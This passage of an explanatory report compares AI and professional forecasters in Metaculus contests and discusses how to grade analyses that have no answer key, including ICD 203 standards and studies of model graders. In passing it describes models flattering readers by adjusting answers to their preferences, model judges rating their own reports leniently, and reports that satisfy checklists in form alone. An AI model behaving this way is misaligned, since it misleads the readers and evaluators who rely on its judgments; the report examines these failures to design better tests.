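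For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus published the ranges for the first five contests, and the range for summer 2026 is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
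|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. Chance can't plausibly explain an improvement of nearly 19 points, but it could easily explain the remaining gaps in both 2026 contests. In July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus' contests as showing a large human lead, because Metaculus didn't publish the spring results until September.

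The change came sooner than one might have expected from Metaculus (2026), which projected in February that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. However, Metaculus based that projection on a leaderboard of single models with a standard prompt, while the contests use the combined forecast of ten specialized bots.

The professionals still have an advantage that doesn't show in the average scores. In spring they beat the bot team on 64% of the 99 questions. If each question were a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The bots made up most of the difference by winning some questions by large margins. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot that season, and four of ten did so in summer. But the professionals could read one another's work, while each bot forecast without seeing what the others had found, so an individual professional's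 score partly reflects what the group knew.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and people and bots compete individually over about four months. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 5 September a bot won for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

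A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which suits a program that can reconsider every question each morning. De Neufville, whose collaborators at Preseen have done well in the Cup, compares its results to exhibition matches. AI has won only one Cup so far, and the next does not end until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

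### Where the improvement came from

Better models explain at least part of the rise. Since 2024, Metaculus has run its own bots with almost the same prompt, changing mainly the model, and their scores have risen. The prompt includes some of the techniques that human forecasters learn, but those instructions haven't changed, so they can't explain the improvement. The news service that supplies the bots may have improved, but it is unlikely to explain why bots with the same service and prompt score so differently.

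"A better model" can mean one that is larger, reasons for longer, or learned more during training. Newer models also know more recent news. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, warns that Claude Opus 5's later training gives it an advantage in tests on spring 2026 events, because a model that already knows the background can search more precisely. This can make a newer model look like a better reasoner than it is, even when the answer hasn't leaked. Newer models also don't always score meaningfully higher. In the spring contest, the best bot running GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points and one running the older o3 averaged 8.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

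There is little evidence on how much search improves AI forecasts. Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different sources of research. The best source averaged 3.5 points a question and the runner-up 3.2. The bot with no research had a range of plausible scores that overlapped with the runner-up's. The test was too small to measure how much search adds, so the overlap doesn't show that search is worthless.

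Startups offer other explanations. Mantic gives its system specialized, paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use. Liang's inexpensive win suggests that a bot can do well without a startup's budget, but one Cup isn't enough to show that expensive data don't help.

The contribution of human-style technique is the hardest to isolate. Bots with elaborate scaffolds have outscored Metaculus' simple ones, but the scaffolds add searches, data, repeated runs and analytic steps together. FutureSearch ranks models by how prominent each of the CHAMPS KNOW principles is in their work, but a principle can be prominent without improving the forecast. The direct test would be to remove components from a winning bot one at a time, but this would need many questions. Over nearly 300 questions, the top ten bots' average scores were each uncertain by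 about 4 points in either direction, so narrowing the uncertainty to one point would take about 16 times as many. Running the bot with and without a component on the same questions would reduce that number, because much of the luck would affect both versions equally.

### How much of forecasting is judgment

In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he said they were close. He still thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people, but he now believes this matters less, because people often use judgment in place of research they don't have time to do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecaster who couldn't read them might have had to rely on her sense of Ethiopian politics, and could have lost to the system even if that sense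 was much better than the system's.

If he is right, a contest can show that AI is as accurate as the best people without showing that it has their judgment. But contests may also make judgment look less important than it is. Organizers need questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, usually from a public source, and thorough research helps most on such questions.

In a prediction discussed by Astral Codex Ten, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance allows. Parity between AI and people fits both this prediction and the opposite view, that AI is passing through the human level and will keep improving. Results over the next year or two should help show which is right. If AI scores stop rising near the level of the best people, the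 reason could be that the events are unpredictable, rather than that AI has reached the limits of its own ability.

Parity also seems unlikely on some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The experts believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, though policymakers need conditional forecasts more than plain ones.

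Progress in AI has been hard for everyone to forecast. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year at 5%, which Astral Codex Ten counts among a series of underestimates. These underestimates may all reflect the same mistake, since AI's abilities tend to improve together. They may also show a weakness in the standard method of starting from past frequencies, which produces estimates that are too low when progress keeps accelerating. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each.

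AI forecasts of events several years away remain almost untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge there, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

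## Judging assessments that have no answer key

Forecasting contests work because every question eventually gets an answer, but most assessments never get one. An analyst who explains why a neighbouring government called up its army reserves may never see the cabinet minutes. A physician who recommends surgery can't find out how the same patient would have done with medication, and whether her advice was good also depends on how much the patient fears an operation. A minister who asks what a cancelled policy would have achieved is asking about events that did not happen. A leaked document could settle the analyst's question, but nothing could fully settle the other two.

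### Outcomes and process

On the outcome view of good judgment, only a record of accuracy counts. The best argument for this view is that any list of good practices is a theory about what produces right answers, and it can be tested only by checking whether the answers are right. Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were no more accurate than their untrained colleagues, but a reviewer grading thoroughness would have rated them higher because they considered more of the evidence.

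On the process view, an assessment is good if the analyst handled the evidence soundly. Its supporters argue that results depend partly on facts nobody could have known, and that readers have to decide whether to rely on an assessment before they know the result. Knowing the result also biases people's judgment. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a physician's decision to go ahead with a risky heart operation. Participants rated the decision higher when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that the patient had died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

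The obvious problem with the outcome view is that it can reward a lucky guess. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a coup. A careful analyst says 30%, and a man who knows nothing about the country says 95%. If the coup happens, his Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0025 and hers is 0.49. Even a fairly short record is much less likely to mislead than this single result. After ten such cases, he would be ahead only if at least seven coups happened, which has a chance of about 1%.

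The process view works better for a careful analysis that proved wrong. If a physician correctly gives a diagnosis a 90% chance, one such patient in ten will have something else, and she has done nothing wrong. But an analyst can describe any mistake as bad luck, and without a record, a reviewer may be unable to tell a sound 90% from one that should have been 60%.

An AI system might give excellent probabilities for elections and ceasefires but no reasons. It would be sensible to rely on it for the next ceasefire, but much less sensible to accept any explanation it offered of why the last one failed, because its record doesn't test its judgment about causes. Reasons matter most for questions like this, which the record doesn't cover. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a reader has to treat them as an argument and check whether the sources exist and the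 conclusion follows. The argument can pass these checks even if the model reached its conclusion some other way, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author found it.

Intelligence agencies have tried to measure how often their assessments were right. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes a 1951 review by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee of 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers judged 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect", a success rate of 89% among the settled cases. That rate excludes events the committee gave no warning of, and it had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. The reviewers also admitted that they had worded some judgments loosely enough to be right either way.

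A good warning can look wrong afterward, because if the government believes it and mobilizes, the enemy may call off the attack. According to Riehle, the commander of Estonia's armed forces reportedly told his intelligence chief in 2018 that failure was written into his job description.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

Psychologists have tested whether people make better judgments when they expect to answer for their reasoning or for their results. In early laboratory work, answering for reasoning helped more. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people who expected to justify how they had made their judgments were better calibrated than people who expected no questions. People who expected to be judged only on their results were no better calibrated than those who expected no questions.

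A much longer experiment during the Good Judgment Project's tournaments had a different result. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew. But explanations from those accountable for reasoning did more to improve the accuracy of other people who read them. Holding forecasters accountable for both preserved much of each benefit.

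One explanation for the difference is that a forecaster with months of feedback can drop a method that isn't working, while one who is marked on method has less reason to drop it. Nobody can be held accountable for the accuracy of an assessment that has no answer key, so only the reasoning can be marked. The tournament suggests that this is still worth doing for readers' sake. It also suggests testing the marking scheme on questions that do have answers, because without them there would be no outcomes to show that the scheme rewards the wrong habits.

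### The ICD 203 standards, one at a time

The most developed marking scheme in intelligence is ICD 203, the American directive on analytic standards. It sets nine standards of "tradecraft" and was written for human analysts. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a language model complies with them. The table gives an answer for each standard.

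| Standard | What a reviewer can check in a machine's report | How a report can meet it in form alone | What it assumes about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes sources and methods | Each source exists, supports the claim and is recent enough | It calls every source "credible" | Can judge a source's access and motives |
| 2. Explains uncertainty | Probability words come from the permitted list, apart from confidence levels | It gives "moderate confidence" and a stock reason | Has a degree of confidence to report |
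| 3. Separates information from assumptions and judgments | Each stated fact appears in a source | It has headings for "Assumptions" and "Judgments" | Knows what it assumed |
| 4. Analyses alternatives | Each alternative comes with signs that would favour it | It includes feeble alternatives and dismisses them | Little |
| 5. Shows relevance to the reader | It answers the question asked | It adds a general paragraph on "implications" | Knows the reader and the decision |
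| 6. Argues clearly and logically | The main message comes first, and nothing contradicts it | It puts "therefore" between unrelated claims | Little |
| 7. Explains changes from earlier judgments | The comparison matches the earlier reports on file | It claims to be "consistent with previous reporting" | Remembers the earlier view and why it changed |
| 8. Makes accurate judgments | Any forecasts that have since come due | It words its forecasts firmly | Accepts the risk of being wrong |
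| 9. Uses visual information well | Charts match the data | It includes a decorative chart | Nothing |

The third standard is harder to apply to a model than it looks. ODNI, which issued the directive, wants analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. A model can list plausible assumptions that had no effect on its conclusion. A reviewer can check by reversing an assumption in the file and running the model again. If the report lists "the reservists are fully equipped" as a key assumption, but the conclusion stays the same when the file says they have no ammunition, the conclusion did not depend on that assumption.

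The seventh standard calls for an account of how new information or different reasoning led to the current judgment, and it can be tested in a similar way. A program can retrieve the earlier report and compare the two conclusions, which is easier than relying on an analyst's memory. But only rerunning the assessment without the new information can show whether that information caused the change.

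ODNI's own reviewers normally leave out only the eighth standard, accuracy, because they so often can't determine it. The office's rating scale has four levels for most standards, from "poor" to "excellent", but for accuracy it uses "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned" (van Gelder 2019, *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*). Those levels describe how firmly an analyst words a judgment, so a clear, unqualified forecast can get the top rating and turn out to be false. Riehle reports that when ODNI did test accuracy in a 2016 review, about 56% of the Office of Naval Intelligence's products met the standard, compared with 87% of future judgments across the intelligence agencies. The reviewers classed 45% of all judgments as unclear.

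Beyond this list, ICD 203 has broader requirements that analysis be objective, timely, based on all available information and independent of political considerations. Independence matters for models as well as for people with careers to protect, because a model may adjust its answer to please the reader. Repeating the question while changing which policy the reader prefers, as in the test for flattery, would show whether it does.

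Rerunning an analysis cannot establish who is responsible for the result. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, wants ODNI to update the directive to clarify who "owns" analysis produced with AI. The standards implicitly rely on being able to question, retrain or remove the analyst who signs a report.

### How far human reviewers agree

ODNI has two reviewers grade each report separately and then agree on a score, which a third person checks. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested how consistent such grades are. They trained fifteen people, all with or studying for postgraduate research degrees, to use the official scale. Each person then graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards. (The other one concerns earlier reports, and there weren't any.)

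Marcoci and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that differences in score come more from the reports than from the people grading them.

| Number of graders averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Reliability below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor, so a single grader's score is unreliable. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders. The study averaged independent scores, whereas ODNI's reviewers discuss theirs. Discussion might help, or it might let one reviewer dominate. Experienced reviewers could do better than the study's beginners, but real reports are harder to grade than self-contained puzzles.

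Graders can also agree because they share a bad habit. In discussions afterwards, these graders complained of "box-ticking", which meant giving a report marks for having a feature even if that feature was poor. One thought the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another recalled a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Some felt obliged to mark down an analyst who explained a probability badly but pass one who didn't explain it at all.

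A total score can hide serious faults. Van Gelder points out that eight of the standards are worth up to three points each, so a simple total would have a maximum of 24. A report with hopeless logic and full marks for everything else would score 21, or 88%. He mentions Mark Burgman's proposal to set minimum requirements instead, so that a report could be rated excellent overall only if its reasoning was excellent.

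Van Gelder also contrasts scales that add points for good features with reviews that start from full marks and subtract for faults. Looking for faults is often quicker, because the reviewer doesn't have to redo the whole analysis. It should also suit machine-written reports. A language model can easily produce every feature on a checklist, so those features are weaker evidence of careful work than they would be in a person's report.

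### Grading analysis written by AI

No published study appears to have graded AI-written intelligence reports against ICD 203 itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, sets a similar standard that requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, open treatment of conflicting sources and a check by an analyst. None of the papers it covers shows a language model meeting that standard in full. Many treat drafting a report as the same thing as producing verified intelligence.

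*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 situation reports on disasters from humanitarian organizations with 261 that DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts. Kumar drew a list of 15 topics, such as casualties, access and funding, from the professional reports and had other models judge how fully each report covered them. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, one judge gave the best set of machine reports 0.827 and the human reports 0.821. That gap could easily be chance, and the other three judges scored the human reports higher.

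The machine reports looked complete, but across three disasters they contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The models could hardly have done better, because most of those figures never appeared in the posts. An automatic search matched 14% to 20% of them to posts, but when Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, only 4 were genuine. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what these models could do with official data, but it does show a flaw in the grading method, which gave nearly full marks to reports that lacked most of the numbers a relief worker would need.

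Having a model do the grading saves a great deal of time, but its agreement with people is easy to overstate. If two graders each give top marks to 90% of reports at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kumar's best judge matched his verdicts on 91 of 100 items, with a kappa of 0.80. All four judges matched him more than 70% of the time, but only this one had a kappa above 0.7. Kumar had also approved the list of topics, so the result shows that a model can apply his categories but doesn't show that other experts would accept them.

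Experts may agree very little with one another. In *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026), three analysts graded machine-written questions and answers based on geopolitical reports. On the 100 items that all three graded, the average kappa was only 0.24, partly because most items got top marks and one analyst was stricter than the others. By the paper's published averages, GPT-5.4 gave the same grade as the two more typical analysts 80% and 75% of the time, while those two matched each other 88% of the time. *GeopoliticalQA* nevertheless concludes that GPT-5.4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. It did match them better than the strict analyst did, but that is a lower standard.

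In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model agreed with experts more often than they agreed with one another. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts preferred the same report 58% of the time, while the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Consistency alone could explain this result, and ten pairs are too few to show much more, so it doesn't establish that the model is a better judge than an expert. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report, two experts will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with each expert 70% of the time.

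Models seem to be more reliable at ranking systems than at grading single reports. For their HypoArena benchmark, Zhong and colleagues had experts and a model compare 1,500 pairs of hypothesis lists. The resulting rankings of the systems were almost identical overall, with a correlation of 0.98. A ranking averages many verdicts, so mistakes in individual comparisons can cancel out. Agreement was much weaker in biomedicine, where the two rankings put only about three quarters of the pairs of systems in the same order. When the model scored answers on a five-point scale instead of comparing them, at least 95% of scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher, so the scores did little to separate good answers from excellent ones.

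A model may also favour its own work. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a study of peacebuilding reports, human experts gave GPT's reports 62% of the available points and LLaMA's 64%. GPT gave its own reports 100% and LLaMA's 93%. Favouritism may explain why GPT scored its own reports higher than LLaMA's, but most of the inflation was leniency, since GPT also scored LLaMA's reports 29 points higher than the experts did. Using a judge from another company would reduce favouritism, but that judge could still be too lenient.

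### How medicine scores judgment calls

Medical educators have long needed to mark answers to questions on which good physicians disagree. In a script concordance test, the examiner describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds a finding, and asks how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced physicians answers first, and a student's answer earns more credit the more panelists chose it.

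For example, the question might describe a patient with sudden chest pain and a possible tear in the aorta, then add that blood pressure differs between the two arms. If 9 of 15 panelists choose +2, 5 choose +1 and 1 chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 5/9 and 1/9 of a point. The method allows for reasonable disagreement, which an ordinary answer key does not. But it can't reward someone who is right when the panel is wrong.

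McCoy, Swamy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025). The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%. The models matched or beat medical students but did worse than senior trainees and specialists. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, treating a finding as decisive when most of the panel saw it as a modest clue. Newer models may have improved, but the result contrasts with the very high scores that models were already getting on ordinary medical exams.

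Other tests use rubrics, in which physicians list the points a good answer should contain. The trial in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on management decisions used a rubric. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* that, on the same kind of case, OpenAI's o1-preview earned more than 80% of the points, while physicians using their usual references earned about a third. Models therefore look far better than physicians on a rubric, but worse than specialists on a concordance test.

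The format of the tests probably explains much of this. A rubric gives credit for thoroughness, which is easy for a model, while a concordance test allows only one short answer and penalizes exaggeration. Neither kind of test shows what would have happened to a patient.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies the rubric method on a larger scale. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, and some criteria subtract points for harmful or misleading advice. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI sells the models it tested, but it published the conversations and criteria so that others could check them.

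### Six tests an evaluator could run

An evaluator who can't score an assessment directly can still test the system that wrote it. Each test below would miss something, so the evaluator needs several.

| Test | How to run it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on nearby questions | Score forecasts on related events that will soon be settled | Errors about causes or distant events that don't affect these forecasts |
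| Coherence | Check whether the system's related probabilities fit together | A consistent account that is wrong throughout |
| Response to new evidence | Add, remove and reverse facts, then compare the conclusions | A bad starting point, and evidence that nobody thought to add |
| Sourcing | Open each source and check the claim against it | Selective use of true facts, or a dozen sources that all repeat one rumour |
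| Stated limits | Withhold an important document and see whether the report mentions the gap | Gaps the evaluator doesn't know about |
| Usefulness | See whether people who read the report make better-reasoned decisions | Persuasive reports that are wrong, and sound ones that readers don't want to believe |

Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that the neighbouring government called up its reserves to prepare for war, and a 60% chance that it was bluffing. No one can score that judgement, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. The system might put the probability that the reservists go home within 60 days at 10% if war was planned and 70% if it was a bluff. It should then give an overall chance of 46% (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7), which an evaluator can score after 60 days. If the reservists do go home, that also helps answer the original question, because the chance that war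 was planned falls from 40% to about 9%.

The same case can test how the system responds to evidence. The evaluator adds a report of field hospitals near the border, which experts consider three times as likely if war is planned as if it isn't. The odds that war is planned should rise from 2 to 3 (40%) to 2 to 1 (67%). Small departures from 67% mean little, because the experts' "three times" is itself a judgment, but an estimate that hardly moves, or jumps to 95%, needs explaining. The evaluator should also try adding an irrelevant fact and reordering the facts, neither of which should affect the conclusion.

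A misleading machine report is more likely to pass the sourcing test than any other. In Kumar's study, an automatic search traced 85% to 90% of the figures in the machine reports to the posts, and nearly all of the matches he checked by hand were genuine. The models had mostly not invented their numbers, but their reports included very few of the numbers that mattered. The test of stated limits is meant to catch such omissions. An evaluator can check whether a caveat is boilerplate by also running the system on the complete file and seeing whether the report still warns of "limited information on casualties".

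Usefulness is the hardest to measure. According to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, Sherman Kent, who drew up the early chart of probability words, treated usefulness as a key criterion and considered analysis useless if it had no link to a decision. De Neufville similarly objects that people who have to act need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances, which a bare probability doesn't tell them. To test a report's usefulness, an evaluator could give the report to half of a group of officials and only the source documents to the other half, then ask each official to choose a policy and name the evidence that would change the choice.

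A reader's reaction is an unreliable guide to quality. In October 1990 an American estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and would probably break up, with serious ethnic violence. The estimate was right but had little effect on policy. Riehle cites research attributing this to competing crises, senior officials who considered themselves experts on the country, and the estimate's own conclusion that the United States could do little. Judging the estimate only by whether officials used it would have missed its accuracy.

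The time experts need for grading will limit how often anyone runs the full set. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written investment research, checks financial forecasts and factual claims against data and leaves only the qualitative parts to graders. An expert still needed tens of hours per report, so its developers used a model for most of the grading. An evaluator who does the same should first plant known faults in some reports, such as a missing alternative or a source that doesn't support its claim, and count how many the model finds.
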